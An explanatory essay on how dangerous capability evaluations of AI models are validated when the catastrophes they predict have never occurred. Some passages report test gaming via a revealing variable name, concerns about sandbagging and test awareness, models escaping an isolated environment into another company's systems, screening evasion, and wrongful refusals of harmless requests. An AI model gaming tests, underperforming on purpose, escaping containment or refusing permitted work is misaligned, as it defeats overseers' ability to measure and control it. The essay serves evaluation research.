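# Validating dangerous capability evaluations when the harm they predict has never happened

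## What dangerous capability evaluations claim, and the outcome that is missing

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The harms are mostly biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own in ways their makers cannot stop. AI companies run these tests on new models before release, usually with some outside help, and governments run their own through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. A bad enough result can delay a model's release or training.

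People normally decide whether to trust a predictive test by comparing its past predictions with what happened. The worst harms that dangerous capability evaluations are meant to predict have not happened yet, so there is nothing to compare those predictions with. Companies and governments still have to decide, several times a year, whether a score is high enough to act on, and it is not obvious what could justify inferring a danger that nobody has observed from a score.

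Evaluators can't test a model by having it start an epidemic, so they begin with a threat model, which states who would cause the harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. They then devise a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes three approaches. The easiest is to compare a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer already judged safe to release, but this is only as reliable as the earlier judgement. A developer can also test for a particular skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as laboratory technique. The most direct approach, though slow, is to simulate a long stretch of the attack by having novices work through harmless versions of the steps, some with the model and some without.

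OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a High and a Critical threshold for each kind of danger. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, even if no one plans to release it. Such rules can delay training. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had paused until new safety and security requirements were in place.

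### The assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

A recent example is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's current flagship model. The testers got access on October 26, 2026, sent preliminary findings on October 30 and delivered their final report on November 13, four days before the public release. They worked with several variants of the model, including a "railfree" one that had neither the separate filters that block hazardous requests nor the trained tendency to refuse them.

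The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory problems in virology, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio also gave the model longer tasks as an agent. When asked to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, the railfree variant reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of the reference performance, depending on the tool. It scored 69.8% on a test of getting genetic sequences past the screening that DNA synthesis companies apply to orders, slightly below its predecessor GPT-6 Astra. Overall, SecureBio judged that the model remained highly capable, with mixed changes and no distinct step up.

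SecureBio's most important finding, in its own view, was about refusals. With the separate filters switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of the requests in the screening test, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. This part of the evaluation didn't depend on any theory about epidemics, because the testers could observe both the fault and the repair directly.

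A capability rating, by contrast, is a claim about what people could do with the model in the world. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold in biology and chemistry, according to the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

### From a score to a catastrophe

To get from 61% on a virology test to a conclusion about epidemics, one has to make four inferences in a row:

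score → capability of the model → performance of a person using it → success of a real attempt → harm

**From score to capability.** A score reflects what a model can do only if the model could not get around the test and the testers drew out its best performance. Evaluators call drawing out that performance elicitation, which includes prompting, tools and extra training. One example of a model getting around a test comes from a protein-binding test that OpenAI describes in the GPT-6 Astra system card and has since retired. The model had to find the true binders among five candidates without being told how many there were, but some interim versions worked out the number from a software variable whose name contained "single_true".

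Scores also depend on how refusals are counted. On a multiple-choice test of tacit laboratory knowledge, the kind people learn by doing the work, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes, the score rose to 90.00%. The threshold was 80%, so whether the model reached it depended only on the scoring rule. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of the calculation. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra did, and worries about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

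**From capability to a person's performance.** A model that answers well does not necessarily make its user competent, because the user still has to ask the right question, recognise a good answer and carry it out by hand. Only the improvement over what the person could have done anyway counts, which the field calls uplift. OpenAI's High threshold in biology refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, relative to the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known threats. A commentary titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this wording leaves open whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The objection is a good one, since a written test scored against experts cannot show how many novices the model would enable. Trials with novices have so far given different results for writing a protocol and for completing the lab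 work, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

**From performance to a successful attempt.** Participants in a study work with harmless organisms in a supervised laboratory, and their materials are supplied. An attacker has to obtain the materials, avoid notice and complete every step, including any the study did not test. CSIS pictures each actor as standing on a partly built ladder. A state programme or a trained virologist already has most of the rungs, so a model that adds two more may bring them within reach of the goal while leaving a novice far below it. The same score can therefore imply a different level of risk depending on who uses the model. Even a demonstrated success may be of limited use to an attacker. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on an earlier OpenAI model, says that the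 railfree variant reliably found a way past a commercial screening algorithm, but the reviewers judged that a malicious actor would find it inconvenient to use.

For a successful attempt to lead to harm, someone must want to cause it, the release must work, the disease must spread, and the public-health response must fail to contain it. No test of a model measures these conditions. They depend on how many people intend harm and on the state of the defences, both of which can change while the model stays the same.

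### How a prediction normally earns trust

Validation means gathering evidence that a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. Weather forecasters can do this almost daily. Suppose a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on 200 days. If it rains on about 140 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often it rains. A barometer does not give a probability, but if low readings regularly come before rain, its readings have criterion validity, meaning that they agree with the outcome they are meant to predict. Forecasts can be calibrated without having criterion validity. If a forecaster announced the yearly average chance of rain every morning, the forecasts would be calibrated but would not help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

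Both checks need many days, some wet and some dry. But the harms that dangerous capability evaluations are about have not happened. Nobody is known to have used an AI model to carry out a biological attack with mass casualties, and no AI system has escaped human control with catastrophic results. Cyberattacks are a partial exception. According to CSIS, for example, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

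Even if many attacks had occurred, nobody could compute the calibration of a "High" capability rating, because the rating is not a probability. Someone would first have to specify how often harm should follow a High rating, with what safeguards, and over what period.

### Ruling a danger out

Because the harm has never happened, developers rely on the rule-out argument. It holds that the dangerous task includes some easier task that they can test safely, and if the model fails the easier task, it cannot succeed at the dangerous one. The argument is appealing because it seems not to need a catastrophe to validate it.

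Two papers from 2024 gave the problem its present form by stating the argument's assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three assumptions behind any judgement that an existing model is safe: the evaluators have thought of all the relevant routes to harm, a model must be able to do the proxy task in order to do the dangerous one, and the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argue that regulation should require developers to publish and justify such assumptions, and that development should stop where the justification is inadequate.

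If success at a proxy task is necessary for a dangerous capability, a model that fails the proxy lacks the capability, but a model that passes may lack it too. Concluding that the capability is present requires the converse claim, that success at the proxy implies the capability, and this needs a different kind of evidence. For example, experts might persuade us that no one can grow a virus without being able to troubleshoot a failed culture, but a model that troubleshoots cultures on paper could still be of little help to a beginner. We can support the claim that the proxy is necessary by studying the task and looking for ways to do it without the proxy skill, whereas the converse has to be tested with people in a laboratory.

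The two findings also depend unequally on elicitation. If a model fails a task, the testers may not have tried hard enough to draw out the capability, a doubt that doesn't arise if it succeeds. Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Its main example is a model whose success rate on one kind of software exploit rose from 5% to 71% when other researchers built better tools around it.

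Suppose, for illustration, that before testing we give a model a 20% chance of having the dangerous capability, and that a model without it always fails the proxy. If testers would get a capable model to pass 95% of the time, a failure lowers the 20% to about 1%. If they would get it to pass only half the time, a failure lowers the 20% to about 11%. A failed test is evidence against the capability in both cases, but its strength depends on how often capable models pass, which the test itself does not measure.

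Barnett and Thiergart are less absolute about misuse by people than their claim about upper bounds might suggest. To rule out misuse, evaluators only need to draw out more of the model's abilities than attackers can, even if they don't find its true limit. They can do this by testing versions without safety training, or by fine-tuning a model for the dangerous skill, as long as attackers can't do the same. If attackers stole the model, the two sides would be on roughly equal terms. Evaluators also lose their advantage when a model acts on its own, because it might use abilities they never found or hide them during the test. I expect readers to accept this asymmetry even if they find the proposed halt to development too strong a remedy.

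Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about future models. A company that wants warning before a danger arrives has to assume that a milder precursor ability will appear first, that its tests will catch it, and that enough time will pass before the dangerous ability follows. They list seven assumptions of this sort. They write that a good track record could give forecasters some confidence, but that none existed and there might not be many generations of models in which to build one.

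### When the model passes

The rule-out argument works only while models fail the evaluations. In June 2025 OpenAI executives told Axios that they expected successors of the company's reasoning model o3 to reach the High level in biology (Fortune, 2025). The following month OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and run code, as High, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice. It then did the same for GPT-5. In 2026 OpenAI extended this reasoning to cybersecurity, announcing that it could not rule out Critical capabilities.

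This shifts the burden of proof. A model used to count as safe enough unless it passed the tests. Now a model that passes gets the safeguards, even though passing does not show that it is dangerous. OpenAI explains its reasoning in the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra. It hypothesises that learning laboratory work is a main bottleneck for novices, and it uses four written tests of that skill. GPT-6 Astra exceeded the threshold on three of them when refusals were counted as successes. Two of those three may be saturated, meaning that strong models score so well that the results no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI decided to treat the model as High as a precaution, and added that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

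In the invented example, saturation means that models without the dangerous capability also pass the test. A pass therefore leaves the 20% unchanged. The test no longer provides reassurance, but a pass is not a reason for more alarm either.

On the fourth test, which asks open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.36%, or 45.37% after adjusting for refusals, against a threshold of 54%. If OpenAI regarded passing this test as strictly necessary for helping a novice, this failure alone would have ruled out the danger, whatever the other three results were. OpenAI evidently does not regard it as necessary, and the four tests together serve as rough indications. The threshold for this test is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile of a group of 19 scientists. That is a sensible reference point, but no one has shown that a novice becomes dangerous when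 the model outscores that expert, and it is hard to see how anyone could show this directly without outcomes.

Precaution is easy to defend when underestimating a model's danger might lead to a great many deaths and overestimating it inconveniences some biologists. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-6 Astra wrongly refused about 2% of harmless biology requests. The loss of information is a bigger drawback. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra has the same rating sixteen months later, after a long run of improvements, so the rating is little help in judging how the risk changed over that period.

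The rule-out argument has meanwhile moved up a level. The Critical threshold in biology concerns a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra need not count as Critical because it fell short on all four of the current tests:

| What the model had to predict | Best score | Indicative threshold |
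|---|---|---|
| Whether altered shells of a harmless virus will package properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How single changes affect a well-studied human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations will arise in a virus of bacteria (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

These are better proxies than multiple-choice questions because most of them require the model to match unpublished results from real experiments. The margins are also wide. But the same card describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model could do, and concluding that the model is not Critical requires an upper bound. OpenAI says thresholds for three of the four are difficult to set, and a survey of 14 outside experts helped set them.

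Some of the recommendations in the 2024 papers are now practice. Outside testers get railfree models, which gives them the advantage over attackers that Barnett and Thiergart wanted evaluators to have. OpenAI publicly states its hypotheses about bottlenecks, but stating these assumptions does not justify them. It shares its detailed attack scenarios only with a few trusted reviewers, because publishing them might help an attacker. That reason is sound, but without the scenarios, outsiders cannot judge whether they cover the routes that matter.

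The newest tests are closer to real laboratory work and harder to interpret. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a railfree GPT-6.2 Astra and found it weak at this. OpenAI had told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialised knowledge, so the result does not necessarily apply to a virologist who spends a week on careful prompting. In another exercise, the model ran several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, designing the experiments, operating the instruments and recovering from mistakes without human steering. OpenAI does not yet have a threshold for a concerning score on this exercise.

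## What years without an incident can show

When a test result is hard to interpret, one option is to wait and see. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and there has been no known AI-assisted epidemic in the four years since. How much this should reassure us is a question of elementary probability that surgeons also face.

If an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided that n is above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends this shortcut, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a surgeon has performed an operation 100 times without a death, the risk of death could still be as high as 3%.

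The rule is easy to derive. Suppose the event has the same probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without the event is then (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

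If each year is one trial, bounding the annual risk of a catastrophe below 0.3% would take 3/0.003 = 1,000 years without one. The four years since ChatGPT are too few for the shortcut, but the exact equation gives an upper limit of 53% a year. Earlier decades don't help, because they are evidence only about the risk without AI.

A best guess at the annual risk, as distinct from the upper limit, requires a prior, meaning a distribution of belief held before seeing the data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting estimates when no events have occurred. After four years without an incident, a prior that treats every annual risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives an estimate of 17%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 10%. Neither estimate deserves much trust, since both come mostly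 from the prior.

Comparing two definite hypotheses is more useful. Suppose an optimist puts the annual risk at 0.3% and a pessimist at 1.5%, which is roughly how experts in one forecasting survey rated the risk of a human-caused epidemic before and after a particular advance in AI. A year without an incident has a probability of 0.997 if the optimist is right and 0.985 if the pessimist is. A run of n such years is therefore (0.985/0.997)^n times as likely if the pessimist is right as if the optimist is. It would take about 247 years for this ratio to fall to 1/20, which would favour the optimist by 20 to 1. After four years without an incident, someone who started out undecided between the two would be just over 51% confident in the optimist.

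Waiting does not help the pessimist either. Even if the pessimist is right, there is an 86% chance that the next ten years will pass without a catastrophe. A catastrophe would favour the pessimist by only 5 to 1, and about 133 quiet years would cancel that out. Companies release several models a year, so they can't settle a disagreement of this size by waiting.

### Software that must almost never fail

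Engineers faced the same difficulty with the computers that fly airliners, which are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that if a program has run for T hours without failure, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure at T/(T + t). This gives even odds that it will last as long again. To get even odds on a billion more hours, the observer would first have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

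Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected time to the first failure is about 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and the paper notes that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

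Neither paper argues that such reliable systems can't exist. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, according to statistics from very many copies in service. They argue that nobody could have known this beforehand from testing alone. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they stand by the message but object to readers who credit them with a fixed numerical limit, because what an assessor can justify depends on the system and the evidence available. They add that faster computers have made much longer simulated tests feasible, so doubts about whether the test setup is trustworthy now matter more. Similarly, AI evaluators can repeat a proxy task thousands of times without learning whether it resembles the real one.

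Researchers later tried to make up for short tests with other evidence. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, and assessors who lack one tend to pick a mathematically convenient one. When there are no failures in the data, that choice can determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a statement the assessor can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target. It then uses the least favourable prior that fits this statement.

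*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the classical calculation, the rule of three, a car must drive 275 million miles without a death before an assessor can claim with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human needs only 69 million such miles, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

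The 90% prior needs evidence behind it. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulations, formal checks of simple backup systems that can stop the car, and the history of how many similar systems that passed the same checks turned out to be sound after long use. Dangerous capability evaluations have no such history, so a developer who feels 90% sure of an evaluation can't point to comparable cases in which such confidence proved right nine times out of ten. The prior also matters more as the test gets shorter. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand, must more or less believe this before testing starts.

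### Nobody knows how many people have tried

The relevant trials for AI are serious attempts to cause mass harm, so a billion users don't shorten the test the way 10,000 copies can shorten one from a million years to a century. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, but nearly all of them want something harmless, and a conversation about a recipe doesn't test whether a model can help someone grow a virus.

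*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) expresses annual risk as the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from a success. For biological attacks, it gives no value for the number of attempts and calls the rate of successful sophisticated attacks in the modern era "effectively zero". Four years without a successful attack limit only the product of the first two terms, to about 0.75 successful attacks a year at 95% confidence. That limit allows for 100 attempts a year with a success rate of up to 0.75% each, or one attempt a year with a 75% chance of success. In the second case, the model could be extremely dangerous, and we would have been lucky that so few people tried.

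AI companies do see some attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five biological cases, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic selected its cases for being notable, so they don't show how common misuse is. It is also unclear how many of the five to count as attempts. Fox Business describes them as research that could potentially aid weapons development. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, thought they involved "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", as The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported. Any count from zero to five could be reasonable, and it would leave out anyone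 who used an open model on their own computer.

Even a reliable count of zero incidents would have more than one explanation. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* says biological weapons are rarely used because they are hard to make and because they are bad weapons. An attacker can't aim a virus or choose when it spreads, and a bomb or a gun serves most purposes better. If difficulty has kept attacks rare, a model that removes the difficulty could make them abruptly more common, but even a very capable model might change little if the main reason is that the weapons don't appeal to attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't settle which reason matters more, because it finds it difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold back people who want such weapons.

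### New models and old records

The rule of three assumes that the risk stays the same from one trial to the next, but the models keep changing. Engineering standards set strict conditions for counting a product's past service as evidence. For its two most demanding safety levels, the European railway standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours of operation, at least two years of experience, and detailed documentation of even minor changes (quoted in Schäbe and Braband, *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, 2015).

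Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of a clean record carries over to a new version. Suppose that version A of a car has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no road testing of its own. If the assessor is 99% confident, B needs about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. That is more than A needed, because A had a strong prior case for its safety, whereas the case for B relies on the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than A.

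Unlike a new version of a car, which is supposed to be safer, a new AI model is supposed to be more capable, and its dangerous capabilities may improve along with the rest. It would therefore be hard to justify starting with 99% or even 80% confidence that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one. The years without an incident before its release still provide some evidence, since a new release doesn't change how many people want to cause an epidemic or how hard it is for them to obtain materials. But that record doesn't show how much the additional capability would help them, which is what an evaluation is meant to measure.

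### When acting on a warning hides the outcome

An AI developer that gets an alarming test result adds safeguards. If the safeguards work, no harm follows, and the warning looks like a false alarm. Weather forecasts are easier to check because a forecaster can't prevent the rain.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same problem in a self-driving car with a monitor that can override the driving software. If the monitor lets the car continue, the sensors usually record whether that was the right decision. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, braking may or may not have been necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct from the logs what the car would have done without the override and how other drivers would have reacted. The answer depends on the model they use.

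AI developers' decisions about biological weapons have the same structure. According to company statements that Anterola and colleagues collected, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as able to help novices, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Anthropic lists real-time filters, monitoring and access controls among its protections for models in this category. It judged the model's ability to help more sophisticated users to be well below the level of concern, so it used lighter safeguards against that risk.

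| Model and type of user | Evaluation result | Safeguard | Known mass-casualty attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, novices | Treated as dangerous, provisionally | Filters, monitoring, access controls | None |
| GPT-5, novices | Treated as dangerous, without definitive evidence | Those OpenAI requires at its High level | None |
| Claude Opus 4, sophisticated users | Well below the level of concern | Lighter | None |

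The outcome is the same in every row. In the first two, the safeguards may have contained a real danger, there may have been no danger to contain, or the safeguards may have been inadequate but nobody took advantage. In the third, the evaluation may have been correct, or it may have missed a danger that no one exploited. So far, a test that always indicated danger would have the same record of outcomes as one that never did.

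Developers could use part of the engineers' solution by replaying blocked requests to a version of the model without safeguards. This would show what the model would have written, but not what the person would have done with it. Anterola and colleagues point out that users can remove the safety layers from open-weight models, which anyone can download, so these models come closer to a real comparison. Once such a model matches the scores that caused concern, the developer's safeguards no longer hide whether the predicted harm would occur. The number of attempts would still be unknown, and only a catastrophe could confirm the warning.

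### How much a clean record is worth

One might object that all this is too sceptical. A great many people have used capable models for years, some of them presumably malicious, and nothing terrible has happened. This is indeed evidence, and the same arithmetic gives its strength against different estimates of the annual risk:

| Annual risk | Chance of four quiet years | How far they favour a risk of 0.3% instead |
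|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 16 to 1 |
| 10% | 66% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1.5% | 94% | 1.05 to 1 |

Anyone who expected a catastrophe within a year or two of ChatGPT's release should therefore have changed their mind, but someone who thought the risk was 10% a year has little reason to. The record is also shorter for the models that matter most, since OpenAI first treated a model as High capability in biology in July 2025. The lack of an incident since then is only about 2.6 to 1 evidence against even a 50% annual risk. An attack might take many months to prepare, so the record so far is very weak evidence about the latest models.

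Heavy use would be much stronger evidence if we knew that many people had seriously tried to cause harm. If 300 attackers had used a particular model and all had failed, the rule of three would put the chance of success below 1%. But the rule requires the attempts to be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption for software and finds that, when the prior evidence is weak, a cautious assessor's confidence can fall as failure-free runs accumulate. Attackers' attempts could be correlated too. If all 300 had given up when a DNA supplier rejected their orders, we would have good evidence about the supplier's screening but almost none about how much the model could help someone who got past it.

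## Construct validity when there is no outcome to compare with

Psychologists faced the problem of missing outcomes long before AI developers did. No event in a person's life establishes how anxious or intelligent they are, so psychologists can't check a test of either trait against the true answer. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed a way to validate such tests without that answer. Their article grew out of the work of an American Psychological Association committee that spent the early 1950s deciding what a publisher should investigate before selling a test.

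Cronbach and Meehl use the word "criterion" for the outcome that a test is meant to predict. They propose construct validity for cases in which no criterion fully defines the quality of interest. They call that quality a construct, meaning something that a theory assumes but nobody observes directly. The evidence for the test comes from checking the theory's other predictions about people who score high or low.

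Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a questionnaire on attitudes to the church, whose designers compared the scores of churchgoers and non-churchgoers. Churchgoing isn't the same as a favourable attitude, since some people attend out of habit, but if the two groups had scored alike, the designers would have had good reason to doubt the questionnaire. A perfect separation would also have been suspicious, because it would have suggested that the questionnaire measured attendance rather than attitude.

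### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl call the theory around a construct a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. It is a web of predicted relations that connects the construct to observable things and to other constructs. Take virology troubleshooting, the ability to work out why an experiment with a virus failed. A theory of this ability might predict that:

- virologists score higher on the test than biologists from other fields;
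- a model that answers written questions well can also find the fault in the raw records of a failed experiment;
- leaving virology papers out of a model's training lowers its virology score more than its cybersecurity score;
- beginners rescue more failed experiments with a high-scoring model than with a low-scoring one.

Researchers then check the four predictions one by one, which they can do without an epidemic. Each correct prediction supports both the test and the theory, and Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to correct predictions that involve very different kinds of observation. Rescued experiments would therefore add much more support than a second written test in the same format.

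A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the study that checked the prediction may have been flawed. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) provides an example. It contains 20 tasks built from the records of real drug discovery and genomics laboratories. In each task, an AI agent sees the records that existed when the lab had to make a decision, and must commit to a next step. It is marked against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the lab decided. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria. The same model scores about 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the expert baseline. Anyone who took the virology score as a measure of laboratory judgement would have expected it to do better on *LabBench*.

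One explanation is that the virology test measures knowledge and not judgement. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, which makes this explanation the most plausible for now. Another is that the theory that the two skills go together is wrong, since choosing an experiment in drug discovery may have little to do with diagnosing a failed viral culture. The marking may also be too narrow, because another good scientist might reasonably have made a different choice from the lab's. If experienced scientists from other laboratories tried the tasks and also met only two in five criteria, the marking would be the most likely explanation.

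Trained virologists can do the practical work but score 21.6% on the virology test, while models with no laboratory experience score around 60%. So the score can't simply measure practical competence. Strict marking may explain part of the gap, and breadth of reading probably explains much of the rest, since a model has read about far more techniques than any one virologist has used. If so, a high score shows only that the model could be a well-read adviser.

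### Planted errors and real failures

Psychologists use several types of evidence for a construct, including content evidence, which concerns whether the questions cover the work they are supposed to represent. For a nursing exam, experts would compare the questions with a description of what nurses do. For a dangerous capability evaluation, the corresponding description is the threat model, so content evidence can only be as good as the threat model.

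A test can miss part of the work it is meant to cover. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026), a biochemist at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that a model may be able to identify errors inserted into a published protocol without being able to help a user troubleshoot a failed experiment.

When a test writer changes a step in a working protocol, the mistake is on the page and the model is asked to find it. But a real experiment can fail even if the written protocol is correct, because of a contaminated reagent or a faulty incubator, for example, and the evidence might be a blurry image that the user describes badly. A good adviser has to ask about things the user didn't think to mention. Beginners, the people OpenAI's High threshold in biology is about, are the least likely to mention them.

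OpenAI has tests of both kinds. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life sciences model, reports ProtocolQA, which uses altered protocols, separately from TroubleshootingBench, which uses errors from real laboratory work. Both are still written tests. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) raises another concern about content, that many benchmarks use charts and images chosen for scientific papers. These may be clearer than what a scientist sees on an ordinary day, when experiments fail and observations conflict. OpenAI therefore built a benchmark of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data.

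The format of a question also changes what it measures. Batalis asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then to pick it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who can't answer the first question will get the second right by elimination. An attacker who needs to know why a culture died has to work it out without a list of possible answers.

### Agreement and distinctness

Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same ability. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on the original Virology Capabilities Test and on an updated version that makes shortcuts harder. If the model had got many answers right from clues in the wording, its score should have dropped on the new version. It didn't, which counts in favour of the test. But both versions consist of written questions, so their agreement doesn't show that the model could do the work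 in another form.

Discriminant evidence shows that a test is not measuring something else. A questionnaire meant to detect depression, for example, should not detect anxiety just as well. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns this idea into a statistical test for algorithms whose true target cannot be observed. The evaluator names one or more acceptable stand-ins for the target and one outcome that the algorithm should not be predicting. The algorithm passes only if the data show that its prediction errors are smaller for every acceptable stand-in than for the forbidden outcome. An admissions algorithm that Coston tested passed with gender as the forbidden outcome but not with race. Failing to pass is inconclusive, because the procedure may miss discriminant validity that exists.

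Coston's method is for algorithms that predict yes-or-no outcomes, so evaluators would have to adapt it. For example, a virology test might have to predict success in harmless virology work better than it predicts success in accounting. If it predicted both equally well, it would be measuring general intelligence rather than skill specific to virology.

### A worked example

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske combined the two types of evidence in the multitrait-multimethod matrix. According to Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, they wanted to give researchers a practical method, which the nomological network did not provide. The researcher measures at least two abilities, each by at least two methods, and tabulates all the correlations.

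The numbers below are invented. Suppose testers give 30 models a multiple-choice test and a set of agentic tasks (long tasks done with tools) in both virology troubleshooting and cybersecurity.

| | Virology, multiple choice | Cyber, multiple choice | Virology, agentic | Cyber, agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Virology, multiple choice** | (0.92) | | | |
| **Cyber, multiple choice** | 0.80 | (0.90) | | |
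| **Virology, agentic** | 0.55 | 0.40 | (0.85) | |
| **Cyber, agentic** | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.70 | (0.88) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how similar a test's results are when it is repeated. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains that they replace the 1.0 each test would have if correlated with itself, and that they should be the highest values in the table. They are the highest here, so each test measures something consistently.

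The correlations of 0.55 and 0.58 are the convergent evidence, because they are between different methods of measuring the same ability. Models that do well on virology questions tend to do well on virology tasks, and likewise for cybersecurity. The correlations between different abilities measured by different methods are lower, as they should be, at 0.40 and 0.42. The difference suggests that the virology tests have something in common besides what they share with the cyber tests.

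The problem is the correlations of 0.80 and 0.70, which are between different abilities measured by the same method. A model's score on virology questions correlates more strongly with its score on cyber questions (0.80) than with its performance on virology tasks (0.55). Campbell and Fiske would conclude that the method has a large influence on the scores. The multiple-choice tests may largely measure skill at multiple-choice tests. A developer who saw only the reliability of 0.92 in the first column would not detect this problem.

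The test method can strongly affect results. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, and 99% when connected to the test through a different software adapter, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test (quoted in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*). In biology, an unreleased model tested in April 2026 exceeded all the expert scores on SecureBio's written tests, but its performance on the agentic tasks was "strong albeit less conclusive".

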